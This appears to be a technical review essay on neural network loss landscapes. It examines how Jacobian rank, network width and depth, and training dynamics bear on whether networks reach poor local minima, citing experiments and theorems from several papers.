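$$r = 10d + (H-1)\,d\,(d-1).$$

By the reasoning behind Proposition 2, r independent features fit on average r/5,000 of the squared norm of noise targets. The table shows what J would be, as a share of ½‖Y‖², if every network reached its ceiling.

| Width | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers |
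|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 25 | 95% | 83% | 71% |
| 50 | 90% | 41% | 0% |
| 100 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

At width 50, the ceilings are 500, 2,950 and 5,400 dimensions for one, two and three hidden layers. Since the paper plots the square root of J, the colours would represent 95%, 64% and 0% of the maximum. A heat map of pure noise would fade to zero as width and depth increase, which is the pattern that Kawaguchi and colleagues report. J would reach zero at 500 units per layer with one hidden layer, and at 67, 49 and 29 units per layer with two, three and seven.

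The decline is still real, because a network that memorises noise has a low training loss. But Theorem 1 already implies that more independent features mean a lower J, so the measurements add information only where they differ from what the number of independent features predicts.

Random networks may have fewer independent features than the ceiling allows, but for one hidden layer this seems to matter little. Karhadkar and colleagues drew 100 random networks for each combination of width, input dimension and data set size, and recorded how often the Jacobian had full rank. As the count predicts, the width needed for full rank appeared to grow in proportion to the number of examples, and more slowly when the input dimension was higher.

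Deeper networks fall short of the ceiling more often. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, estimated how often random networks reach it when they can be tested on any inputs. The probability rose towards 1 when width and input dimension grew together, and fell towards 0 with depth. It falls with depth partly because a unit in a later layer can be off for every input, and partly because two units in neighbouring layers may never be on together, in which case the weight between them has no effect. However, missing the ceiling by a few dimensions out of thousands would hardly change J, so the problem for the heat maps is smaller than a low probability of reaching the ceiling suggests.

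Looking for units that could be removed can also miss redundancy. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of weights at which no smaller version of the network computes the same function, yet the weights can still move in some direction other than rescaling without changing that function.

Departures in the other direction are more interesting. Real targets depend on the inputs, so a few well-chosen features can fit much more of them than of noise. On the synthetic data, this seems likely for deep networks, but it may not apply to networks with one hidden layer. The paper's appendix describes the tanh network only by its weight matrices. If it had no biases, its output changes sign whenever the input does, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If the trained networks also had no biases, the features of a single hidden layer are input coordinates switched on and off by a unit, and each can be split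 into two parts:

$$x_j\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot x > 0] = \tfrac12 x_j + \tfrac12 x_j\,\mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x).$$

The first part is linear. The second part stays the same when x changes sign, so it is uncorrelated with the targets under a Gaussian input distribution. Over the whole distribution, a network with any number of units could therefore do no better than linear regression on the ten inputs. If J fell further with width, it would be because the network fit the 5,000 sampled points by chance, at roughly the rate it would fit noise. This argument would fail if either network had biases.

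The image sets have 100,000 target values, so the dimension count explains less of the fit there. For 8 by 8 images and a width of 100, the ceilings at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 7,300, 17,200 and 27,100 dimensions, so if the targets were noise, J would be 93%, 83% and 73% of ½‖Y‖². The ceiling reaches 100,000, enough by count alone for J to be zero, at a width of 283 with two hidden layers and 207 with three. A J near zero in much smaller networks would be evidence that the features suit the labels.

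The features of real images also tend to be more redundant than the parameter count suggests. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 6,000 full-size MNIST images and computed the rank of the Jacobian after training. On random Gaussian inputs, the rank nearly always reached the ceiling. On the training images it fell short, by more as width grew. Up to about 21,000 parameters, the rank was almost the same on 20,000 test images as on the 6,000 training images, so more images would not have raised it. Adding strong noise to the images brought the rank on the training set close to the ceiling, so the limit came from the images rather than the architecture. Parameter counts therefore give a lower bound on J for noise targets on images, and the actual value would be higher.

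### What does the fall during training add?

The number of parameters is the same before and after training, so it cannot explain why J fell. This is the more informative half of the experiment. At least at the weights where training stopped, redundancy had not made the features fit the targets worse than they did at random weights.

With one hidden layer and no output weight equal to zero, a fall in J means that units switched on or off for some training inputs. In a deeper network, J can also fall within an activation region. In either case, the fall is inconsistent with fully lazy training, in which the features do not change.

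No later study in this line of work repeats the heat maps, but *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure* (2019) made a similar comparison. It trained a ResNet20, a convolutional network with shortcut connections, on 9,999 CIFAR-10 images from three classes, using the squared loss. It then projected the labels onto the 50 directions with the largest singular values, out of about 30,000, rather than onto all the tangent features. The share of the labels' squared length outside these 50 directions is an upper limit on J relative to ½‖Y‖².

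| Training | Share outside at initial weights | Share outside at trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, correct labels | 48% | 2.5% |
| Adam, correct labels | 51% | 0.6% |
| SGD, half of the labels wrong | 66% | 44% |

(Adam is a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. The study reports lengths, and the table gives their squares.) Training moved the leading directions towards the labels, but much less when half of the labels were wrong. With the corrupted labels, the initial directions were almost useless. They left 66%, and predicting one third for each of the three classes would leave 67%.

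Because the network had about 270,000 parameters, nine times the number of target values, the full J could have been zero from the start, which would have hidden this change entirely. J depends on whether a feature exists, regardless of its strength. In the heat maps, too, training cannot lower J if it starts at zero, so the corner with wide, deep networks provides little information about learning.

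Other studies measure the same tendency with the tangent kernel, the matrix $GG^\top$ built from the Jacobian G. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the network's predictions change most easily. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) found that the kernel became more aligned with the training labels during training, and faster for easy examples. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, analysed a toy model in which the kernel evolves to speed up training, and showed that this produces alignment. They also studied the mechanism in deep linear networks and ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

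The size of the effect depends on how the network is trained. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports experiments in which larger learning rates shifted the alignment further towards the leading eigenvectors. Kawaguchi and colleagues used a single learning rate, so their trained maps might differ at another. Stronger alignment need not lower J, though, because the kernel can become better aligned by strengthening directions already in the span.

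Judging redundancy by rank alone would have been misleading. In the width-30 network where Bona-Pellissier and colleagues saw the rank fall during training, the loss also fell.

### Why J cannot register the initial scale

Multiplying all the weights leading into a hidden unit by a positive number c and dividing the weights leading out of it by c leaves the predictions unchanged. The tangent features of the incoming weights are divided by c, and those of the outgoing weights are multiplied by c. This rescales some columns of the Jacobian without changing their span, so J is unchanged. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the rank.

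Without biases, J is also unchanged if we multiply all the weights in one layer by c without compensating elsewhere. This multiplies every prediction by c, so L changes. But no unit switches on or off, the features of that layer stay the same, and those of all other layers are multiplied by c. If Kawaguchi and colleagues had drawn the same random weights with a standard deviation 100 times larger or smaller, their heat maps for initial weights would have been the same.

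This invariance is useful if J is meant to describe which functions a network can reach nearby, because rescaling a unit doesn't change the function. But training does depend on scale, so the invariance is a drawback when using J to predict it. In the example above, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 takes about 300 steps to bring s from 0.1 to 0.9 and about 760 steps to bring it from 0.001 to 0.9, but J is zero throughout both runs.

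The initial scale affects the trained maps indirectly, by changing which weights training reaches. The paper tested only one scale for each width, so its results can't separate the effect of network size from the effect of initial scale.

### Cutoffs and a missing factor of ½

To compute J, one has to decide which singular values of the Jacobian count as zero, because rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny positive numbers. Kawaguchi and colleagues discarded singular values below

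$$\tfrac12\,\sigma_{\max}\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{d' + d + 1},$$

where σ_max is the largest singular value, ε is the machine precision, and d′ and d are here the numbers of rows and columns. They repeated the calculation with two other common cutoffs and found the same qualitative results. They also computed the projection in one go, because adding up the separate terms of Theorem 1 could have accumulated rounding errors and exaggerated the benefit of width and depth.

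These checks guard against rounding errors, but a direction just above the cutoff still counts as much toward the rank as the strongest one. For three hidden layers of width 50 on the synthetic data, the Jacobian has 5,000 rows and 5,550 columns, so the cutoff is about 10⁻¹⁴ of the largest singular value in double precision, or 6 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision.

Gradient descent reduces the error at very different rates along these directions. In the linear model, each step multiplies the error along a direction with singular value σ by 1 − ησ², where η is the learning rate, and training is stable only if η is below 2/σ_max². If σ is a thousandth of σ_max, more than 99% of the error along that direction remains after 1,000 steps. Even with a momentum of 0.9 and the largest stable learning rate, about 96% remains. In the ResNet20 experiment, the error also fell quickly along the 50 leading directions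 and slowly along the others. A low J may therefore depend on directions that a run of 40 epochs never uses.

The paper also defines J in two ways. The main text includes a factor of ½ that makes J equal to L at critical points, but the appendix formula, which was used for the calculation, omits it. If the plotted values follow the appendix, they are all too high by a factor of √2. This would not change the trend within a map, but it would affect comparisons with training losses.

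### What a decisive version would report

A better experiment would report L and J side by side for every network, along with the gradient norm and the smallest nonzero singular value, and would continue training until the bound on L − J was small. Measuring L and the gradient norm takes almost no compute, but the Jacobian takes much more. For 10,000 images of 64 pixels and three hidden layers of width 100, it has about 2.7 billion entries, or 22 gigabytes in double precision, which helps explain why the images were so small.

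The same experiment should also compute J for randomly shuffled targets, to separate learning from counting. Shuffling keeps the inputs, the features and the size of the targets, but destroys the relation between inputs and targets. At the trained weights, the features have adapted to the original targets, so there are two possible comparisons. Projecting the shuffled targets onto those features would measure how specific the features are to the task. Training another network on the shuffled targets would measure how well a network of that size memorises.

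The synthetic targets should come from a ReLU network no larger than the smallest network trained. The lowest possible loss would then be zero at every size, so any loss remaining at a local minimum would show that the minimum is poor. Training each size from several random starts would show how much the results vary, which the published maps do not show. Repeating the runs with a few different initial scales and learning rates would test whether the trend depends on those settings. If L matched J at the end of training and fell faster with width than it did for shuffled targets, the experiment would support the claim that larger networks have better minima for reasons beyond having more parameters.

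## What training losses do networks of growing size reach on image data?

Feedforward networks generally reach a lower final training loss on image data as they get wider, and even modest sizes can fit many image sets perfectly. This is weaker evidence about poor local minima than it looks, because a wider network also has a lower best possible loss, and many runs stop before they reach any minimum.

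### Recent measurements

Few recent studies report how training loss changes with width. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) reports it for networks with four hidden layers, trained to tell 3s from 8s on 11,982 MNIST images. The final squared loss per image was 0.066 at width 128, 0.058 at width 256 and 0.049 at width 512. At width 1,024 it depended on the step size. The networks used softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU, and each had a single run of 250 steps, with every step computed on all the images.

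A shortage of parameters is unlikely to explain these losses, since even the narrowest network has about 150,000 weights and biases, more than twelve times the number of targets. The runs were probably too short. The study tracked the tangent kernel of the width-512 network on 100 of the images, and its smallest eigenvalue (after division by the number of images) settled at about 0.062. In the linear model of training, 250 steps of size 0.001 then remove only about 1.5% of the slowest part of the error. The smallest eigenvalue on the full set of images can only be lower. The differences between the three losses therefore mostly reflect how fast the networks train.

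Other studies report training accuracy, the share of training images that the network classifies correctly. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports it for 10,000 MNIST images, with several random starts per width. Accuracy was 97.1% at width 8 (6,514 parameters) and 100% at width 32 (27,562 parameters) and above. These parameter counts match three hidden layers of equal width.

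Perfect accuracy only requires the correct class to get the highest score for each image, a much weaker condition than zero squared loss, which requires the network to match all 100,000 target values exactly. The Jacobian of this network cannot have full rank below width 101, about three times the width at which accuracy became perfect.

*Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) shows the same pattern for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 10,000 units. For every training-set size, the error rate on the training images reached zero once the network was wide enough. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) covers ReLU networks of several widths and depths on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, but each run stopped when the squared loss reached 0.01, so the final loss was the same at every size.

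### Three older experiments

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer at each of five widths. Each network trained for 200 epochs on MNIST images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The final losses varied less as width grew. Choromanska and colleagues concluded that poor local minima are a major problem for small networks and matter less as networks grow.

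However, the losses they plotted are test losses, measured on images that the networks had not seen. Choromanska and colleagues also divided them by a fitted function of width, to make the averages roughly equal, so the plot shows only the relative spread. They did report how closely training and test loss were correlated across the 1,000 runs:

| Width | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
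| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

At width 500, differences in training loss account for only about 17% of the variance in test loss. The narrowing spread of test losses is therefore weak evidence about the spread of training losses in the widest networks.

Their theory treats the training loss as the energy of a spin glass, a physical model of a disordered magnet. It relies on independence assumptions that they call possibly unrealistic. In this model, the local minima of a large network lie in a band just above the global minimum. Gradient descent gets stuck near the top of the band, and going from there to the global minimum takes exponentially long. The model therefore implies that larger networks have local minima more similar to one another, but a global minimum that is harder to find.

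Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and again with random ones. For the fully connected networks without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the training accuracies were:

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of width 512 | 1,209,866 | 100% | 99.34% |
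| 3 of width 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues write that these networks converge to zero loss, but the shallower one, with an accuracy of 99.34%, misclassified about 330 of the 50,000 images. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss on an image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for a misclassified image, since the correct class then has a probability of at most one half. The shallower network's mean loss was therefore at least about 0.0046. The experiment used only one width, so it shows no trend with width, but it does show that networks of this size can memorise nearly arbitrary labels. Random labels increased the training time by only a small constant factor.

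Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, looked for the smallest network that still fits its data. They started with a network large enough to classify every example correctly, then made it narrower at fixed depth until it could no longer do so within a set number of training steps. They called the number of parameters at that point N*.

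For P random inputs with random labels of 1 or −1, N* grew roughly in proportion to P and hardly depended on depth. Networks with about 8,000 parameters could no longer fit the data once P exceeded about 2.85 times the number of parameters, or some 23,000 examples. The MNIST task was to classify digits as even or odd, with each image reduced to ten numbers. N* was smaller than for random data, by a margin that seemed to grow with the number of images. It was nearly the same with one, three and five hidden layers.

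So few parameters were enough partly because many of these runs used a squared hinge loss, which is zero for an example once the output is on the correct side of zero by a margin of ½. Like accuracy, this loss requires outputs to satisfy inequalities rather than match exact values.

Geiger and colleagues also explain why poor minima should disappear in large networks. The curvature of the loss has two parts. One part comes from the examples that the network has not yet fitted, each of which adds upward curvature in one direction. The other comes from the curvature of the network's output. For ReLU networks on random data, they argue that it is downward in half of the N directions, where N is the number of parameters.

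At a local minimum, something must offset this downward curvature. Geiger and colleagues measured that the kinks of the loss do so in 21% to 25% of the directions. The unfitted examples must offset it in the remaining quarter or more, and there are at most P of them, so a poor minimum requires N ≤ 4P. The argument assumes that the output remains sensitive to nearly all the weights. This assumption fails if a whole layer is dead, and Geiger and colleagues point out that poor minima are then easy to find at any size.

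Networks smaller than N* keep a training loss above zero, either because no setting of their weights fits the data or because training gets stuck before finding one. Geiger and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck, because N* shifted slightly with the optimiser, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule, none of which changes what a network can represent. N* also fell when they trained for longer.

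### A wider network has a lower floor

The lowest loss a network can reach never rises with width, because a wider network can reproduce every function that a narrower one computes and may also compute functions with lower loss. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, describe the ways to add units without changing the function. The simplest is to add a copy of a unit with the same input weights and divide the output weights between the two. With ReLUs, one can instead divide the input weights and copy the output weights.

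Adding the floor to the two parts that Sun and colleagues distinguish gives the final loss of a run at width d:

$$L_{\text{final}} = L^*_d + (L_\infty - L^*_d) + (L_{\text{final}} - L_\infty),$$

where $L^*_d$ is the floor and $L_\infty$ is the loss that the run would approach if it continued forever. Only the middle part, the gap, can come from a poor local minimum. Suppose the floor is 0.30 at width 10 and 0.10 at width 20, and fully converged runs end at 0.35 and 0.20. The loss falls with width, but the gap doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

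When the lowest achievable training loss is zero, any loss that remains after full convergence is the gap above that minimum. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) notes one such case, in which a single hidden layer has more than 4,000 units and the output weights alone can fit 4,000 MNIST training images. In practice, much smaller networks are enough. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) used the same number of images and found that the training loss reached about zero at a width of about 50, where the number of parameters matched the 40,000 target values.

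Above that width, the final loss was about zero, so training had come close to a global minimum. Below it, the final loss was positive, but nobody knows how much of it was the lowest loss those networks could reach and how much was training falling short of that. On tasks like this one, the final loss alone therefore can't show whether a narrower network ended at a poor local minimum.

### Ways to separate the floor from the gap

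One approach is to train many networks of the same size from different random starts. These networks have the same floor, the lowest loss possible at that size, so any difference in their final losses must come from the gap above it or from unfinished training. The floor is at most the lowest loss among the runs. Choromanska and colleagues did 1,000 runs per width, which would suit this purpose if the training losses were available in their original units.

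A later paper, *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), trains networks on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps each, with 64 random starts per width for 20% label noise and 16 per width for entirely random labels. The paper uses these runs to study predictions on new images, but their training losses would also be enough for this comparison.

This approach fails if every run gets stuck at a similar loss, because the gap then looks like zero. This would happen in the two-unit example if every run started from small positive weights. Synthetic tasks with a known minimum avoid the problem. Huang and colleagues used one such task, with 10,000 random starts per network size.

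In principle, one can compute the lowest training loss that a network with one hidden layer can reach. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, do this for the squared loss plus weight decay. Their method lists every activation pattern that a single unit can produce on the training data. It gives each pattern two linear models, one for units with positive output weights and one for units with negative ones, and requires each model to be consistent with its pattern. A penalty on the lengths of the weight vectors sets most of them to zero.

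This problem is convex, so every local minimum is global. Its optimum equals the lowest loss that a wide enough network can reach, and the width needed is at most the number of examples plus one. For narrower networks, the optimum is only a lower bound on the loss. Pilanci and Ergen compared it with the losses SGD reached from ten random starts on toy data, and some runs of the narrower networks stayed above it.

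The full calculation is impossible on image data because there are too many activation patterns. Ten examples with two coordinates allow 20 patterns, but 10,000 examples with 64 coordinates allow about 10¹⁶⁵. Pilanci and Ergen suggest sampling patterns at random and report that this often beats ordinary training. The result is an upper limit on the lowest possible training loss, as is the best loss from many runs.

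Belkin and colleagues took a third approach, starting each larger network from the trained weights of a smaller one. Without this reuse, the training loss did not fall steadily with width, because the smaller networks were very sensitive to their initial weights. With reuse, the larger network begins close to the smaller one's final loss, so any further fall shows how much the extra units can reduce the loss from there.

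But the extra units need some randomness and can't be exact copies. Sareen and colleagues prove that splitting a unit only multiplies the gradients of the duplicated weights by their shares and leaves the other gradients unchanged. If the smaller run ended where the gradient was zero, the enlarged network's gradient is also zero, and gradient descent does not change the weights. Reusing trained weights also hides whether training from random weights gets stuck, because the loss falls with width in either case.

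### Does training stop at a minimum?

The regression formula for the loss holds only where the gradient is zero, and training may end far from such a point. In *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024), the size of the gradient over the whole training set fell during training on CIFAR-10 with a good optimiser. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the gradient grew while the loss was still improving.

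Small networks can also take very long to converge. Geiger and colleagues trained a tanh network with 2,232 parameters on 11,000 random examples. The loss still curved downward in 11 directions after 10 million steps and in six after 100 million. In their ReLU networks, the loss still curved downward in about 10% of directions at the end of training. Kinks in the loss may hold the weights in place despite this curvature, or training may not have reached a minimum.

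As in the linear model, gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum where the sharpness (the largest curvature in any direction) is above 2/η, because each step overshoots by more than the last.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers just above that value. The loss fluctuates from step to step but falls over longer periods. Lowering the learning rate made sharpness rise again until it reached the new, higher value of 2/η.

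Such runs can still end at a minimum. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, analyse a simple function on which gradient descent oscillates and then converges to a point whose sharpness is just below 2/η. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that there is no useful minimum to reach when a network is trained with weight decay and the scale of some weights does not affect its output, as happens with normalisation layers. The gradient of the data loss is at right angles to those weights and the gradient of the penalty points along them, so the two cannot cancel unless the weights are zero.

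The step size gives another reason why wider networks might reach a lower loss. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum with sharpness above 200. Sareen and colleagues found that wider networks had lower sharpness and converged faster. At a fixed step size, a wider network might therefore do better because more of its good minima are flat enough for gradient descent to settle at, even if it has just as many poor ones.

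A very small gradient doesn't prove that a critical point is near. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) studied methods that search for critical points by shrinking the gradient. These methods can get stuck where the gradient's size is at a local minimum but not zero. Frye and colleagues call these points gradient-flat because the loss is locally linear in the direction of the gradient.

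One of their examples is a function whose slope at x is x³ − 6x + 9. The slope is zero only at x = −3, but the slope also has a local minimum of about 3.3 at x = √2. A search for zero slope that starts to the right of √2 can stop there, while gradient descent on the function itself would continue to −3.

They then ran 100 searches on a network with two hidden layers that learned to reproduce MNIST images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. Only 14% ended at likely critical points, 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest ended in neither. One search stopped at a point that was not critical, although the gradient there was smaller than any that occurred in ordinary training of the same network.

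These results cast doubt on the evidence of Dauphin and colleagues, who had found that critical points with higher loss have a larger share of downward directions. Frye and colleagues reproduced this pattern using points that were mostly not critical. The few points that were probably critical did not follow the pattern, and were saddles with the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero. In another experiment, Frye and colleagues found a poor local minimum for an overparameterised classifier trained on 50 randomly labelled images.

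### Cross-entropy has no finite minimum once the data are fitted

Results for the squared loss do not carry over directly to most image classifiers, which use cross-entropy. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the cross-entropy on one example is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right).$$

The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), is always positive and shrinks as the margin y f(x) grows. If a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its output weights (and any output bias) increases every margin and lowers the loss, so its weights cannot be a minimum or any other critical point. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. If every example has a margin of 1, the mean loss is 0.31. It falls to 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at 10, although the classifications are the same in all three cases.

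Training never converges under these conditions, as Geiger and colleagues point out, so the final loss depends on when training stops, which favours networks that train quickly. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), narrow networks took up to seven epochs to reach 99% training accuracy on MNIST, and the widest took two. After the same number of epochs, the wide networks have had more time to increase their margins, which can lower their cross-entropy even though the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero at every width.

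The same problem affects a comparison of depths in *Mathematical Modeling and Convergence Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The networks had between 6 and 16 densely connected layers, meaning that each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones. The average cross-entropy over five runs fell as layers were added, with diminishing gains, but training lasted a fixed 50 epochs on SVHN and 150 on CIFAR-10. (Plain networks without such connections can train worse when they are deeper.)

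Poor outcomes can also occur without a poor local minimum. Take the earlier example with inputs 1 and −1, but give both the label y = 1 and use cross-entropy. If both input weights are positive, the output for the input −1 is zero, and the total loss is

$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2)}\right) + \ln 2.$$

Starting from positive weights, gradient descent increases all four weights forever, and the loss falls towards ln 2 ≈ 0.69 without reaching it. With one positive and one negative input weight, the same network could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Training has failed on half of the data, even though this region contains no poor local minima.

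## How wide must a network be before poor local minima become rare?

For the squared loss, the required width ranges, depending on the theorem, from one hidden unit per training example down to about one per $d_x$ examples, where $d_x$ is the number of input coordinates. For 10,000 images of 64 pixels, these widths are 10,000 and 157 units. At the smaller width, poor minima are rare only in the sense that few activation regions contain one. With weight decay, even that guarantee can require an astronomically wide network.

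### One unit per training example

Suppose the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, m. Its outputs form a matrix with a row for each unit and a column for each example. If this matrix has rank m, some choice of output weights fits any targets exactly. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, pointed out that training is then easy because one can leave all earlier weights at their random starting values and train only the output weights. This is a convex problem, and its solution is a global minimum for the whole network. They expected the matrix to have rank m with high probability because the units are nonlinear, but warned that networks this large will overfit.

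With ReLUs, the table can have rank below m. In the two-unit example, its rank is 1 when both input weights are positive, and training only the output weights then ends at a loss of 1/2. The weights that make the rank fall below m can fill whole regions with ReLUs, whereas with smooth units such as sigmoids they form a set of zero volume.

Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, treated the case where all layers train. They assume that one layer has more units than there are training examples and that no later layer is wider than the one before it. Their argument follows the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weighted sums in each layer:

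- At a critical point, the derivatives in the layer above the wide one are orthogonal to all the outputs of the wide layer. Those outputs span the whole space, so the derivatives are zero.
- If a layer's derivatives are zero, so are those of the next layer up, provided that every unit has a positive slope and the weight matrix between the layers has full rank. Full rank is possible here only because the layers do not widen.
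- Repeating this step up to the output shows that the error there is zero.

The second step fails for ReLUs because a unit that is off has slope zero. Nguyen and Hein note that softplus satisfies their conditions and can approximate the ReLU as closely as one likes. However, this substitution does not make training any easier. If we replace the ReLUs in the two-unit example with a softplus whose slope is 1/(1 + e^(−20z)), the poor minimum disappears, but the gradient at the same weights is only about 10⁻⁹. Gradient descent would need something like a billion steps to get away.

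The theorem also does not cover low-rank weight matrices, though Nguyen and Hein conjectured that these give no poor minima either. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018) later constructed degenerate poor minima in sigmoid networks. It also proved that in extremely wide networks, every poor minimum belongs to a connected set of minima from which some path leads out without increasing the loss. *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (2017) extends Nguyen and Hein's analysis to a class of convolutional networks, again with one layer that has more neurons than there are training samples.

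Few practical networks are this wide. Nguyen and Hein's examples of unusually wide layers have 10,000 units for 50,000 training examples and 400,000 units for 1.1 million.

### One unit per $d_x$ examples

The one-unit-per-example results use only the outputs of the wide layer and ignore the contribution of its input weights. With one hidden layer, each unit's input weights supply up to $d_x$ independent tangent features, so $d = m/d_x$ units could be enough to give the Jacobian full rank. A critical point with a full-rank Jacobian has zero loss.

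*No bad local minima* (Soudry and Carmon, 2016) proves that under this same width condition, $d_x d \ge m$, every differentiable local minimum of a leaky ReLU network with one output has zero loss, for almost every data set. The result assumes that each unit's slope on each example is multiplied by its own fixed random factor, similar to dropout noise. For any one activation pattern, the Jacobian is rank-deficient only for a set of factors with zero volume. There are finitely many patterns, so almost every choice of factors gives a full-rank Jacobian for all of them.

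In the two-input example, if the units have a slope of 0.1 when they are off and both input weights are positive, the units still respond in the same proportions to both inputs, and the lowest loss in the region is about 0.6. If noise then changes the two units' slopes on the input −1 by +1% and −1%, an exact fit becomes possible, but only when the products of input and output weight are about −549.5 for the first unit and 550.5 for the second. The noise has turned the poor minimum into a very long, almost level slope, and the smaller the noise, the further away the solution is.

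Soudry and Hoffer (2017), in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, argued in general terms that, by continuity, an infinitesimal perturbation cannot change the loss at a poor minimum unless the weights go to infinity or the minimum moves onto a kink. Infinitesimal noise is therefore a weak basis for conclusions about ordinary networks. However, Soudry and Carmon also trained standard ReLU networks without noise, on random data and on subsets of MNIST. With one hidden layer as wide as the input, the classification error reached zero once $d^2 \ge m$. The features they checked had full rank in all of these runs, though they sometimes did not at widths of about 20 or less.

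Soudry and Hoffer dropped the noise and measured volume instead. They define the angular volume of a region as the probability that random Gaussian input weights fall in it. For Gaussian inputs and two classes, they compare the regions that contain a differentiable minimum misclassifying more than a fixed share of the examples with the regions that contain a perfect classifier. With high probability, as m grows, the ratio of the two volumes is at most about

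$$e^{-\gamma\, m \ln m},$$

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the chosen share. The proof first shows that an activation table with a poor minimum of this kind must have low rank, and then that random weights almost never produce such a table.

The theorem compares two volumes that may both be tiny, since the proof only guarantees that the good regions have a volume of at least about $e^{-2m\ln m}$. Most of the weight space could therefore lie in regions with neither kind of minimum. The required width is also larger than $m/d_x$ by a factor of $\ln^4 m$. For 70,000 MNIST images this factor is about 15,000, so the formula, with its constants ignored, gives a width of 1.4 million units. The theorem doesn't apply to a network that wide, because it assumes fewer units than examples.

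In the experiments, far smaller networks were enough. Soudry and Hoffer divided the classes of each image set into two groups and trained one hidden layer with about as many weights as images:

| Data | Images | Hidden units | Training images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | 89 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 16 | 0% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 1,280,000 | 105 | 0.1% |

Perfect classification does not imply a squared loss of zero, and each row covers a single network size. In a separate test on random Gaussian data, with five times as many first-layer weights as examples, the final mean squared error was between 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻⁷ in every run. The weighted sum closest to a kink was at least about 10⁻³ in size, so these runs had ended at differentiable minima.

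### Counting activation regions

Karhadkar and colleagues count regions rather than measure them, and they need neither noise nor Gaussian inputs. Their main theorem concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases. It holds for almost every data set. Choose a small tolerance ε. If

$$d \ge \max\!\Big(\frac{m}{d_x},\; C \ln\frac{m}{\epsilon\, d_x}\Big)$$

for a certain constant C, then in all but a share ε of the activation regions, every differentiable critical point with nonzero output weights is a global minimum.

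The proof reduces the problem to whether a random square matrix of zeros and ones is singular. The Jacobian has full rank if the columns $a_i \otimes x_i$ are independent, where $a_i$ lists which units are on for example i and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Karhadkar and colleagues divide the examples into at most $d_x$ groups of at most d, then consider a special data set in which all examples in a group are the same coordinate vector, with a different vector for each group. For these data, the columns are independent if the vectors $a_i$ within each group are independent. The vectors in a group of d form a random square matrix of zeros and ones, and Bourgain, Vu and Wood (2010) proved that such a matrix is singular with probability at most about $0.72^d$ for large d.

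Each table that works for the special data also works for almost every data set. This is because whether the Jacobian is deficient depends on whether certain polynomials in the inputs are all zero, and a polynomial that is nonzero for one data set is nonzero for almost all of them.

The condition that d is large matters here, because small tables are often singular. Of the 16 possible 2×2 tables of zeros and ones, 10 are singular, and at size 8 about 45% still are. At size 20, the most common causes of singularity are two equal rows or columns, or a row or column of zeros, and together these have a probability of at most 0.04%.

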